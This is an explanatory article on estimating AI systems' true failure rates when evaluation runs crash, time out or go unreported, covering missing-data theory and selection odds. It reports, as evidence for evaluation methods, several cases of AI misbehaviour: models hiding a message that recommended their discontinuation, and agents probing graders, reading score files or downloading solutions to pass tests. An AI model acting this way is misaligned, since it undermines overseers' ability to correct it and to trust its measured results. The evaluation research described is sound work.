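# Estimating an AI system's true failure rate when failed evaluation runs go unreported

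## Runs, failure rates and the ways an outcome can be missing

In an AI evaluation, a researcher gives an AI system a task, lets it work, and applies a grading rule to what it did. Companies, government institutes and academics publish the results as rates, such as the share of attempts in which a coding agent fixed a bug or an office assistant leaked a confidential file. These rates cover only the attempts that were published. Some attempts crash or run out of time, and researchers disqualify some and never report others. If the missing attempts went worse than the rest, the published rate makes the system look better than it is. Statisticians face the same problem when patients leave a drug trial or people decline to answer a survey question, and most of their vocabulary for missing outcomes also applies to AI tests.

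### Runs and failures

A run is one attempt by an AI system at one test task, with one outcome. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and distinguishes it from the task (the test, with its inputs and success criteria) and the grader (the logic that scores the attempt). Testers run the same task several times because a model's output varies from run to run. A model might succeed in 90% of its attempts at one task and 50% at another.

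A failure is a run whose outcome counts against the system on the property tested. A run in which the software broke down, which engineers also call "failed", is a crash and may have no verdict. In a safety test, a failure is an unsafe act, even if the system completes its task. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put 23 language models into 11 simulated settings and counted actions that humans would disapprove of, such as an assistant hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. An assistant that did this would fail even if it sorted every other message correctly. The models took such actions in 21% of about 629,000 runs, in settings that the researchers had adjusted to bring the behaviour out.

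In a dangerous-capability test, the unfavourable outcome is the model succeeding, so each success counts as a failure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute's test of whether OpenAI's models could, unaided, find and exploit a way into a simulated company network where none had been deliberately planted. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is a failure rate of 100%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Its failure rate is 11 out of 11 if the broken run is left out, and 11 out of 12, or 92%, if that run counts as an unsuccessful attack. Compared with leaving unfinished runs out, counting them as unsolved raises the failure rate in a test of a coding agent but lowers it in a break-in test.

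### Where runs drop out

A planned run can go missing at several points before the evaluation is published. The money may run out before the last tasks start. A started run may crash or hit a time limit, and a finished one may get no score because the grader broke or two graders disagreed. The team may also withhold a scored run. The table shows the number of runs at each of these stages in an invented evaluation, and the failure rate obtained by dividing the same ten published failures by that number.

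| Stage | Runs | Ten failures as a share | What a rate over these runs should describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 120 | 8.3% | The whole test as designed, including tasks nobody got to |
| Started | 100 | 10.0% | The system's behaviour whenever it faced a task |
| Finished | 90 | 11.1% | Its behaviour when it reached an end within the limits |
| Scored | 85 | 11.8% | Its behaviour in runs that a grader could judge |
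| Published | 80 | 12.5% | The runs a reader can see |

Dividing the ten failures by 100 instead of 80 counts all 20 missing runs as passes, so it doesn't correct for them. A proper rate over the started runs also needs the failures among those 20 in the numerator.

Software settings partly determine which runs are counted before any researcher looks at the data. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, leaves a run that ends in an error unscored unless the user turns on an option to score it. AISI's *Handling Errors* recommends that option for tests in which an error is itself a meaningful result. In a small example in AISI's *Scoring Policy*, accuracy is 1/2 if one errored run is left out and 1/3 if it is included and scored as incorrect. AISI also warns that if a bug occurs only on certain inputs, automatic retries give those inputs extra attempts and perhaps a better chance of success.

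Replacing excluded runs can hide how many were started. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) gives enough detail to work out that number for one experiment. The researchers began with 135 trials, of which 23 produced no usable observations. They excluded another four and ran one replacement for each. In total they started 139 trials and kept 112, the same number they would have kept if they had lost only the 23.

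Three quantities matter for the rest of the argument:

- The true failure rate, p, is the share of failures among all valid runs started, reported or not.
- The reported failure rate, q, is the share of failures among the runs whose outcomes the evaluator published.
- The reporting share, π, is the number of runs reported divided by the number started.

A run is "valid" if the tester set up the task as designed. A run that began with the wrong files tests nothing and belongs in neither rate. If a power cut interrupts a run, the run is still valid and its outcome is the one it would have reached, so p can be well defined even though nobody has observed every outcome. Deciding whether a run is valid takes some judgement. In some email tasks in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), the hazard appears only after the agent writes to another person. If the agent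 never writes, the paper treats the hazard's absence as the agent's own outcome, not as a fault in the test.

### Three kinds of missing outcome

Complete-case analysis computes the failure rate from the reported runs alone, as if the others had never been started. It is the default in statistical software, and a reader who takes q for p is doing the same thing. Whether it gives an accurate rate depends on why the other outcomes are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out the conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps, and statisticians have since used them to sort missing data into three kinds. In the definitions below, X is whatever the analyst knows about every run started, such as task length.

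Outcomes are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every run has the same chance of being reported, whatever its outcome and whatever X is:

Pr(reported | outcome, X) = π

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, from Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, illustrates data missing completely at random (MCAR) with a weighing scale whose batteries run out. In an evaluation, the equivalent is a server outage that kills whichever runs happen to be in progress.

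Outcomes are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of being reported may vary with X, but among runs with the same X it does not depend on the outcome:

Pr(reported | outcome, X) = Pr(reported | X)

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because the missing runs can differ greatly from the rest. Suppose long tasks time out more often than short ones. The outcomes are still MAR if, among tasks of the same length, the runs that time out would have failed as often as the runs that finish.

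Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that an outcome is reported depends on the outcome itself, even among runs with the same X. The simplest case is an evaluator who drops runs because they failed.

An example shows how each kind of missing outcome affects the reported rate. An evaluator starts 200 runs, half on short tasks and half on long ones. The system fails 10 of the 100 short runs and 30 of the 100 long ones, so p is 40 out of 200, or 20%. In the first case, an outage destroys a fifth of the runs, spread evenly. In the second, a time limit removes 10% of the short runs and 60% of the long ones, regardless of how they would have ended. In the third, the evaluator withholds half of the failures and publishes everything else.

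| Why runs are missing | Failures among reported short runs | Failures among reported long runs | q | Rate after adjusting for task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage (MCAR) | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Time limit (MAR) | 9 of 90 | 12 of 40 | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| Half of failures withheld (MNAR) | 5 of 95 | 15 of 85 | 11.1% | 11.5% |

After the outage, complete-case analysis gives the right answer. A real outage will not remove exactly a fifth of each group, but the resulting error is equally likely to be in either direction and shrinks as the number of runs grows, so the outage only makes the estimate less precise.

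The time limit pulls q down to 16.2%, because the long tasks, where the system does worse, have mostly vanished. An analyst can undo this. Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, go through the repair for a school survey in which older pupils are reluctant to give their weight, and the same steps work here. First split the runs by task length. Then use the failure rate of the reported runs in each group, 10% and 30%, as the rate for the whole group, which is the step that needs MAR. Finally, average the two using the numbers started and not the numbers reported:

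p = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

The repair works only if the evaluator publishes how many runs of each length it started and each length group contains some reported runs. If every long run had timed out, there would be no 30% figure to use.

When the evaluator withholds failures, the same repair barely helps. It raises the estimate from 11.1% to only 11.5%, when the true rate is 20%, because the published failure rate within each group is too low. The published figures show that five short runs and 15 long ones are missing, but not that all 20 failed. The figures would be the same if the missing runs had failed about as often as the published runs of the same length, in which case the outcomes would be MAR and 11.5% would be the right estimate. Carpenter and Smuk (2021) make the general point in *Missing data* that an analyst can check whether observed variables predict which outcomes are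 missing, but can never definitively tell MAR from MNAR with the data alone.

To argue for one kind of missingness over another, you usually need to know how the runs were lost. About 6% of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues started did not complete. The researchers read the error messages and found that over 95% of the errors came from outside infrastructure, such as fetching a key for access to a model, and that they came in bursts during which every new run would break. They concluded that most of these runs had ended before the model produced any output, so its behaviour could not have influenced which ones were lost. This is a good argument for something close to MCAR, but it depends on logs that most readers of an evaluation never see.

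Runs that time out are harder to treat as missing by chance. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, incomplete runs came mainly from agents that got stuck in loops or used up their budget. An agent stuck in a loop was probably not going to succeed, so even among tasks of equal length, the missing runs may be the ones that would have failed. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), the researchers excluded 84 of 480 runs, 37 of them from a condition with malformed error codes, in which Meta's Llama models tended to retry endlessly. They argue that the exclusions do not distort the comparison between models because the GPT models lost no runs, but the comparison sets all of the GPT runs against only the remaining Llama runs. Adjusting for model and condition would fix this if the excluded runs resembled the remaining runs from the same model and condition, but endless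 retrying is a reason to think they did not.

Missing outcomes can also make results look worse. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied whether models can improve the software that runs them as agents. In one check, leaving out seven experimental lineages with affected runs cut the measured gain from 2.80 to 1.02. All seven had shown improvement, and the researchers describe the exclusion as not missing at random.

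"Missing at random" has two senses. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) shows that Rubin's original condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later writers require it of every pattern that could have occurred. Suppose a company has a policy of withholding failures, but this time there are none. Its data are complete, so they meet Rubin's condition. They don't meet the stricter condition, which the formulas above express, because the policy would have withheld any failures. The policy is what matters for deciding how far to trust the company's next evaluation.

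### The 200 unreported runs

The error in a reported rate has a simple form. Chen and Heitjan (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Incomplete Data via Unmeasured Confounding*, write it as the share of outcomes missing, multiplied by the difference between the missing and the observed outcomes. With r for the failure rate among the unreported runs:

p − q = (1 − π) × (r − q)

A larger evaluation does not remove this error. Chen and Heitjan give the example of a survey of 6,136 Edinburgh students, of whom 37.6% declined to say whether they had ever had sex. Among those who answered, 73.2% said yes, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That small standard error covers only chance variation among the students who answered and gives no information about the 2,308 who didn't.

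Now suppose that an evaluator starts 1,000 valid runs of a safety test and reports the outcomes of 800, of which 16 are failures. Then q = 16/800 = 2%, and π = 800/1,000 = 80%. If U is the number of failures among the other 200 runs, the true failure rate is

p = (16 + U) / 1,000

Complete-case analysis estimates the failure rate p at 2%, which is correct only if U, the number of failures among the 200 unreported runs, is exactly 4. The 800 published outcomes are not enough to determine U. It depends on why the 200 runs are missing, and in particular on how much more likely a passed run was to be reported than a failed one. This can be expressed as a ratio of probabilities (λ) or of odds (θ). The question is what U is, and whether anyone can determine it without seeing the missing runs.

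## How published evaluations leave runs out

To estimate how the 200 unreported runs ended, an analyst needs to know that 200 runs are missing and why. Researchers who publish evaluations of AI agents differ widely in how much of this they disclose.

### Infrastructure crashes

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that an agent carries out at a computer's command line. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty tasks in it, released the result as version 2.1, and analysed how the agents' attempts ended. For the analysis they kept only attempts that passed, finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time. They filtered out the rest, about 27% of all attempts, as infrastructure errors. A failure rate calculated from the kept attempts alone is off by about 2.7 percentage points for every ten points of difference between the failure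 rates of the kept and excluded attempts.

The filtered errors include interruptions at the model's provider, failed log-ins, and crashes of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. A failed log-in is unrelated to how well the agent would have done, but a sandbox crash may be related, because an agent can cause one by starting a program that uses up the memory. The 27% figure combines all causes and all agents, so a reader can't tell how much of it the agents caused.

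Other researchers distinguish more explicitly between agent failures and infrastructure failures. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make scientific programs run faster. It counts running out of memory as the agent's failure, but replaces a run if a cloud job disappears or the connection to the model fails. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that repair servers and computer networks. It retries an attempt without a score only if something breaks before the agent starts work. After that, it scores whatever state the agent leaves behind, so an agent can't get a second attempt by cutting off its own network connection. If the agent does so much damage that the grading software can't run, the attempt gets zero.

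*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents gather the necessary evidence before taking actions such as issuing a refund. It counts agent errors as failures and reports infrastructure losses separately as "coverage". Coverage was 100% in the main evaluation, so the reporting share π is 1 and no outcomes are missing.

Counting every crash as a failure would overstate a model's failure rate, because faults in the test environment cause some crashes. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier check of Terminal-Bench by the company Z.ai, which fixed faults in the test environment, including a missing software package that made the agent crash. Z.ai found that these fixes alone raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%, so the faults had accounted for 5.5 points of the model's apparent failure rate.

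A crash with a purely external cause can still be related to the outcome, because a longer run has more time to be interrupted. In *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 26% of the runs it finished in one step and 50% of those that took six steps or more. If every step carried the same risk of a crash, crashes would remove a larger share of its passes than of its failures, and its measured pass rate would be too low. The pass rate of xAI's Grok-4 hardly varied with length, so the same crashes would barely change its score. However, the group sizes in the Grok-4 comparison add up to 343 runs, while three runs on each of the 146 problems would make 438, which leaves 95 unaccounted for.

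### Timeouts and exhausted budgets

Whether a timed-out run has a missing outcome depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the time limit is part of the task, the run is a known failure, but if the test is meant to show whether the agent could do the task at all, the outcome is missing. In a safety test, an agent that runs out of time may not have reached the point where it would have done something unsafe, so counting the run as a pass can make the agent look safer than it is.

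Buchanan and colleagues graded the state each timed-out agent left its task in, and 11.8% of these runs passed, meaning the agent had done the required work but had not stopped. Timeouts accounted for more than half of all failed trials, though the share depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. It was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI.

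With proportions this large, the treatment of timeouts can change a result substantially. Suppose 40 of 100 trials fail, half of those failures are timeouts, and 11.8% of all timeouts pass. About 23 trials then time out, of which 20 fail and three pass. Grading the timeouts gives a failure rate of 40%, counting them all as failures gives 43%, and dropping them all gives 26%.

The researchers also reran some of the agents with up to 32 times the original time limit, which comes close to observing the missing outcomes directly. At the normal limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than with Terminal-Bench's standard harness, Terminus-2. The longer limit closed most of that gap, and it shrank the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to five. Many of the unfinished runs had therefore come from an agent that could do the task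 but needed more time. At the longest limit, few timeouts remained except among small models, and the agents mostly failed the remaining tasks for other reasons. A reader of the original results could not have assumed that all timed-out runs would eventually pass, or that all would fail.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, give no score to runs that exhaust their time budget. They asked agents to find and operate specialist scientific models, varied the agents' setup, and ran each of four tasks 2,160 times. They publish the share of runs that finished and the share of finished runs that did not clearly beat a trivial answer. A reader can use these figures to calculate the failure rate if both unfinished runs and those that did not clearly beat a trivial answer count as failures.

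| Task | Runs finished | Failures among finished runs | Failures if unfinished runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how far light from galaxies has shifted | 76.3% | 53.8% | 64.7% |
| Astronomy questions | 95.3% | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| Classifying DNA sequences | 89.3% | 0.5% | 11.1% |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 61.7% | 8.7% | 43.7% |

On the RNA task, the failure rate is either 8.7% or 43.7%, depending on whether the user cares about runs that never produce an answer. Counting those runs also changes the ranking of the tasks. DNA classification goes from clearly the most reliable task to slightly less reliable than the astronomy questions, though RNA folding has a much lower failure rate than galaxy images in both columns.

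There is also some evidence that the unfinished runs would have gone worse than the finished ones. When the researchers gave small and medium-sized models more time, more runs finished, but the average score of finished runs fell. They suggest that an agent with too little information, or too weak a model, may spend the extra time on an unproductive approach and then submit the result. This would add previously missing poor runs to the average. Those added runs can't fully explain the drop, because it largely persisted when the researchers compared only configurations that completed under every time budget.

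A limit on steps has the same effect as a limit on time. In SpatialBench, 119 runs hit the limit of 100 steps, all of them using one of two Grok models, and all failed. The Grok models averaged more than seven formatting errors per run in their replies and spent many of their steps correcting them. Workman and colleagues kept these runs in the results as failures. With 438 runs per model, the two models' combined failure rate was about 76%. Leaving out the 119 runs would have lowered it to about 73% without changing any other model's rate.

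### Refusals and empty answers

A model may decline a task, or its provider's safety filter may stop the run partway. Leaving these runs out of a capability test makes the system look better. In a safety test, refusing to do something harmful normally counts as a pass, so leaving refusals out raises the reported failure rate.

Three of the 32 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 in Accelerate Bench stopped because Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen requests for dangerous content, flagged them as cybersecurity or biology, although the tasks were ordinary scientific computing. Liu and colleagues score the model by the average share of running time saved. They report 59.4% with the three stopped runs counted as zero and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. The choice has a larger effect on the failure rate, which is the share of tasks on which the agent did not produce a correct program that ran at least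 1.25 times faster. That rate is 16% (5 of 32) with the stopped runs and 7% (2 of 29) without them.

These runs are missing because of their subject and possibly what the agent wrote while working on it, neither of which means the agent did badly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the three tasks, and using its results in place of the missing ones would give Opus 5.5 a score of 65.2%. This implies that Sonnet scored about 62% on them, not far below its overall 67.4%, so the three tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard.

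The substitution is also close to what some users would experience. Anthropic's software can pass a flagged request to an older Claude model, but the researchers sent every request to the model under test, so the flagged runs ended. According to Liu and colleagues, the testing company Vals AI reports results both with such a fallback and with flagged tasks counted as failures, while another tester, Artificial Analysis, scores an attempt finished by a fallback model like any other. It is reasonable to give a flagged task a zero when testing one model and to use the fallback's result when testing the service that customers use, but readers need to know which the tester chose.

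An agent can also stop without giving an answer. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how a main agent handles reports from helper agents that arrive while it is working. The main agent sometimes ended its run before the important report arrived, and the researchers scored those runs zero and kept them in the denominator. They acknowledge that this score doesn't distinguish stopping too early from mishandling a report. Leaving the runs out would have been worse for estimating reliability, because the agent itself decided to stop.

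### Ungradable outputs

Some runs finish without a clear pass or fail. For *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, a report by the company Wajo on its own assistant, Fo, and several competitors, the researchers left out any run on which the graders could not settle on a verdict, and did not replace it. They did rerun tests when the simulated world of businesses and people broke down.

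Readers can estimate the number of missing runs from the report. Each system faced 60 tasks containing a trap, such as a chance to send an email that the user had not approved, and three runs of each would make 180. The published counts range from 169 to 175. Fo's count is 172, so eight runs are missing, almost as many as the ten that graders flagged as violations. The researchers read the flagged runs themselves and found no clear harm in any of Fo's 172 runs. One clear harm among the eight missing runs would raise that count from zero to one.

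These missing runs are unlikely to be a random sample. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* describes a process that applies fixed checks first and uses AI graders only for what those checks can't settle. A run with an obvious violation or an obviously correct ending should rarely be left without a verdict. The runs without one are more likely to be borderline, which suggests that they fail more often than clear passes and less often than clear failures. For a system that rarely fails, their failure rate would be higher than the published rate.

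Subtracting the published count from the planned count gives only an approximate number of missing runs. In the same report, three runs of each of 104 ordinary errands would make 312, but the count for Claude Opus 5.5 is 313. Because a total can include extra runs, a small shortfall may hide a larger number of omissions.

### Runs disqualified for cheating

An agent may look for the answer key, read the grading program or otherwise get a good score without doing the task. Evaluators who find such a run can count it as a success, count it as a failure or remove it. Removing it leaves the outcome missing, and removal is strongly linked to the outcome. Cheating helps an agent most on tasks it can't solve honestly, so the removed runs probably include a higher share of real failures than the rest. If the test measures whether the agent cheats, every removed run is a failure.

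Gao and colleagues found that eight of the 18 combinations of agent and model in InfraBench probed the grading software. They recorded 22 such commands, 19 of them on a single database-recovery task. Most listed the grader's folders or gathered its tests, but one agent ran the grading program and read the files containing its score, and another twice downloaded the published solution. The researchers disclosed the behaviour and left the scores unchanged. The results therefore include every run, but some of the passes may not be genuine.

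Wiedmann and colleagues checked whether excluding runs changed their results. In one experiment, they gave agents a tool that scored their current answer against the correct one, which an agent could misuse by submitting guesses until the score rose. They found this misuse in 4.4% of runs, and excluding those runs barely changed the results. Readers can judge an exclusion when a paper reports the share of runs affected and the results with and without them. In a safety test with a true failure rate of 5%, however, excluding 4.4% of runs could remove almost all of the failures.

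### Reruns that fill the gap

Replacing a lost run produces a full table of results. Accelerate Bench has unusually complete records of what lies behind one. The first version of the benchmark reported three runs on each of 32 tasks for eight agents, 768 in all. Liu and colleagues list the runs that they did not score:

| What happened to the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Connection to the model failed after repeated retries | 215 |
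| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |
| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
| Replaced by a continuation of the same run | 13 |
| Ended with an error of unclear cause | 4 |
| Grading result missing or faulty | 4 |
| Total | 1,195 |

Without this list, the results would look complete, with 768 runs planned and 768 reported, but 427 of the 1,195 runs (36%) have no score in the results. The researchers used completion time and status, never scores, to choose which runs to score, so they could not have favoured good results even by accident. This makes the 65 surplus runs little cause for concern. The 323 failed connections and cancellations are harder to judge because long runs had more time in which to be interrupted.

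Some replacement runs also had easier conditions. A continuation started where the interrupted run had stopped, with a new eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 842 runs, 91 were continuations, and in ten of those the two parts together took more than eight hours.

Rerunning lost runs does not by itself remove the bias they cause. Suppose that an agent's true failure rate is 20%, and that crashes end 30% of the runs that would have failed but only 5% of those that would have passed. Out of 1,000 runs, 140 failures and 760 passes survive, so the failure rate among them is 140/900, or 15.6%. If the evaluator reruns every crashed run until it finishes, the replacements are subject to the same crashes. The final table has 1,000 results, and on average 15.6% of them are failures. The evaluator has started about 1,111 runs to get the same failure rate as dropping the crashed runs would have given.

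Rerunning crashed runs preserves the mix of tasks. If some tasks crash more often than others, but outcomes are missing at random (MAR) among runs of the same task, rerunning gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Dropping the crashed runs without replacement would leave too few results from the crash-prone tasks.

Zeng and colleagues follow this approach in Async-RBench. They rerun any run affected by an infrastructure failure and replace the old result with the new one. The total is therefore 600 runs per agent for each way of delivering the helpers' reports, whether the researchers started 601 or 900. They also don't score unreviewed records as zero. InfraBench's unscored retries likewise keep its total at 36 attempts per agent, but it allows them only for faults that occur before the agent has done anything. Those faults are much less likely to depend on how the agent would have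 performed.

A published rule can also select runs by their outcome. For the eight agents with three runs per task, the first version of Accelerate Bench used the run with the middle score in its main results table. This had little effect on most of the averages. Tencent's Hy4-Preview scored 36.5% by this method and 35.8% averaged over all its runs, while the older Hy3 scored 9.8% and 11.8%. The effect would be much larger for rare failures. If a system fails 10% of the time, the middle of three runs is a failure only when at least two of the three fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues also publish the averages, so readers can see the difference. In version 1.1 they score each agent's first run.

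### Stated exclusions and suspected withholding

Companies also apply exclusion rules to tests of their own models. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The score covered 477 of them, because OpenAI left out 23 whose solutions could not run on its infrastructure. OpenAI also said the score would be 52.1% if all 23 counted as failures. Because the exclusion depended on the task and not on the model's attempt, it could not have been used to drop individual bad runs. But the results contain no information about those 23 tasks, and if they were harder than average, the score is too high.

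This exclusion is documented, with a stated rule and a count. The Accelerate Bench list, the unfinished runs of Wiedmann and colleagues and the 27% filtered by Buchanan and colleagues belong in the same category, although Buchanan and colleagues give only a total. In each case a reader knows roughly how many outcomes are missing and can argue about what they would have been.

If researchers say only that they reran faulty attempts or removed invalid ones, without giving a count, the reader knows that the reporting share is below 1 but not whether it is 0.99 or 0.6. The reader then can't calculate the true failure rate, even if they are confident about how the missing runs would have ended.

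Some reports count incidents but give no suitable number to divide the count by. The InfraBench team used an AI judge to search the agents' logs for dangerous actions and recorded 27 flagged commands. Dividing by the 16,511 commands in the logs gives 0.16%, but the team did not keep a complete record of the commands the judge reviewed and cleared. The number reviewed is therefore unknown, and Gao and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a rate of risk. Logs were also available for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they covered only three of 36 attempts, so the absence of flagged commands is very weak evidence that the model is safe. If a company describes several incidents involving its model without saying how many runs it searched, readers can conclude little more than that the failure rate is above zero.

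Suspected withholding differs from both kinds of documented exclusion. It would mean that a company ran a safety test, saw failures, and kept those runs out of its published results because they were failures. None of the evaluations described here documents such a case. Their exclusions follow technical rules, and most of the researchers disclosed them voluntarily. Companies have privately tested several variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best, but that is selective reporting of capability and doesn't show that anyone has hidden failed safety runs.

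The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that companies don't withhold failures. If a company removed failed runs without saying so, it would publish a lower failure rate and fewer runs, and an outsider couldn't tell this from a smaller test that went well. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to remove failures, and they usually control the logs that would reveal it. These are reasons to ask how many runs a company started, but they aren't enough to estimate how many failures, if any, it left out.

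## Selection odds and what they do to a reported rate

If passed runs are more likely to be reported than failed ones, the reported failure rate is too low, by an amount that depends on the reporting ratio, λ. This is the probability that the evaluator reports a passed run, divided by the probability that they report a failed one. At λ = 3, for example, a pass is three times as likely to be reported as a failure. Deliberately withholding failed runs raises λ, but so do accidents such as crashes that mostly affect failing runs.

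### From reported odds to true odds

The conversion from q to p is simplest in odds. The odds of failure are the number of failures per pass, so a failure rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1/49. Let a be the probability that the evaluator reports a failed run and b the probability that they report a passed one, so that λ = b/a. Bayes' rule then gives the true failure rate in four steps:

1. A share p of all valid runs fail, and the evaluator reports a fraction a of those. Reported failures are therefore p × a of all the runs started.
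2. The remaining 1 − p pass, and the evaluator reports a fraction b of those. Reported passes are (1 − p) × b of all the runs started.
3. The odds of failure among reported runs are the reported failures divided by the reported passes: q/(1 − q) = (p × a) / ((1 − p) × b).
4. Since a/b is 1/λ, the reported odds are the true odds divided by λ. Multiplying both sides by λ recovers the true odds:

p/(1 − p) = λ · q/(1 − q)

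In the running example, the evaluator started 1,000 runs and reported 800, of which 16 were failures. The reported odds of failure are 16/784, or 1/49. If λ = 1, the true odds are also 1/49 and p is 2%. If λ = 3, the true odds are 3/49, so p = 3/52, or about 5.8%. If λ = 5, p = 5/54, or about 9.3%. When failures are rare, p is only slightly less than λ times q.

Epidemiologists use the same algebra when they choose people for a study according to whether they are ill. The University of Toronto's *STA 2101F Notes on 2 × 2 tables, and case-control studies* (2022) go through a 1950 study by Doll and Hill that compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 patients who did not have the disease. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of each, so the study couldn't show how common lung cancer was. It could still show that smokers had about 3.0 times the odds of lung cancer that non-smokers had. Oversampling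 cancer patients multiplies the odds for smokers and non-smokers by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

The same is true of a comparison between two AI systems. Suppose their reported failure rates are 2% and 4%. If λ is 3 for both, their true rates are 5.8% and 11.1%, and the second system's odds of failure are 2.04 times the first's in both the reported and true figures. But if λ is 3 for the first system and 1 for the second, the true rates are 5.8% and 4%, so the first system fails more often even though its reported rate is lower. A ranking by reported rates is correct if λ is the same for both systems, even if nobody knows its value.

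When runs can drop out at several stages, the overall λ is the product of the ratios for each stage. For the agent whose crashes end 30% of the runs that would have failed and 5% of those that would have passed, the chances of surviving are 70% and 95%, so λ = 0.95/0.70 = 1.36. Multiplying the reported odds of failure by λ corrects the reported rate of 15.6% to the true 20%. If the evaluator then withholds half of the surviving failures, λ doubles to 2.71.

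A hidden cause that affects both the outcome and the reporting also moves λ away from 1. Chen and Heitjan calculate how large this effect could be in the Edinburgh student survey, where 73.2% of respondents said yes. If half of the students had an unmeasured trait that tripled both their odds of a yes and their odds of answering, the true share of yes would be about 71.0%. The reporting ratio λ would then be only 1.11, so a fairly strong hidden cause can leave λ close to 1.

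### The selection odds ratio

Clinical researchers usually measure this bias as a ratio of odds instead of a ratio of probabilities. The selection odds ratio, θ, is the odds of reporting a passed run divided by the odds of reporting a failed one. The unreported counts below are averages, so they may not be whole numbers. At λ = 3, the 1,000 runs in the example divide as follows:

| | Reported | Unreported | Total |
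|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 16 | 41.7 | 57.7 |
| Passes | 784 | 158.3 | 942.3 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The evaluator reports 83.2% of the passes and 27.7% of the failures, so passes are about 3 times as likely as failures to be reported. The odds of being reported are 784/158.3 = 4.95 for a pass and 16/41.7 = 0.38 for a failure, so θ, the ratio of these odds, is about 13.

Comparing the columns instead of the rows gives the same odds ratio. The odds of failure are 41.7/158.3 = 0.263 among the unreported runs and 16/784 = 0.0204 among the reported ones. Their ratio is again about 13, because both calculations reduce to (784 × 41.7) / (158.3 × 16). *The odds ratio* (Bland and Altman, 2000) illustrates this symmetry with data on eczema and hay fever in 11-year-olds. The odds ratio is 4.89 whether one compares hay fever in children with and without eczema, or eczema in children with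 and without hay fever. The ratio of probabilities is 3.91 in the first comparison but 4.38 in the second.

Because of this symmetry, θ is the informative missingness odds ratio (IMOR) with failure as the event. Statisticians use the IMOR when they combine clinical trials with missing outcomes. *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Higgins, White and Wood, 2008) defines it as the odds of an event among patients with missing outcomes divided by the odds among observed patients.

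The IMOR is 1/θ when the event is a success, as it is in White and Higgins (2009), *Meta-analysis with missing data*. An IMOR of 0 (infinite θ) then means that every missing outcome is a failure, and an infinite IMOR (θ = 0) means that every one is a success. When both equal 1, the missing and observed patients have the same odds of success.

One of White and Higgins's examples is a trial by Beasley of the drug haloperidol for schizophrenia. The trial reported that 29 of 47 patients on the drug improved, as did 20 of 34 on a placebo, but outcomes were missing for another 22 patients on the drug and 34 on the placebo. Complete-case analysis gives improvement rates of 61.7% and 58.8%, a ratio of 1.05. White and Higgins assume that the odds of improvement among the missing patients were half those among the observed patients in the same group, which means θ = 2. The rates fall to 56.3% and 50.2%,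 and the ratio rises to 1.12. The ratio rises because the placebo group has a larger share of missing patients, so the assumption lowers its rate more. A comparison of two AI systems can shift in the same way if the systems have different shares of unreported runs, even when θ is the same for both.

### Choosing between λ and θ

The two measures can differ greatly. The table shows what several values of λ imply when 16 of 800 reported runs are failures and another 200 are unreported.

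| λ | True failure rate, p | Failures among the 200 unreported runs | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 23 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 42 | 13 |
| 5 | 9.3% | 77 | 30 |
| 10 | 16.9% | 153 | 162 |
| 13.5 | 21.6% | 200 | infinite |

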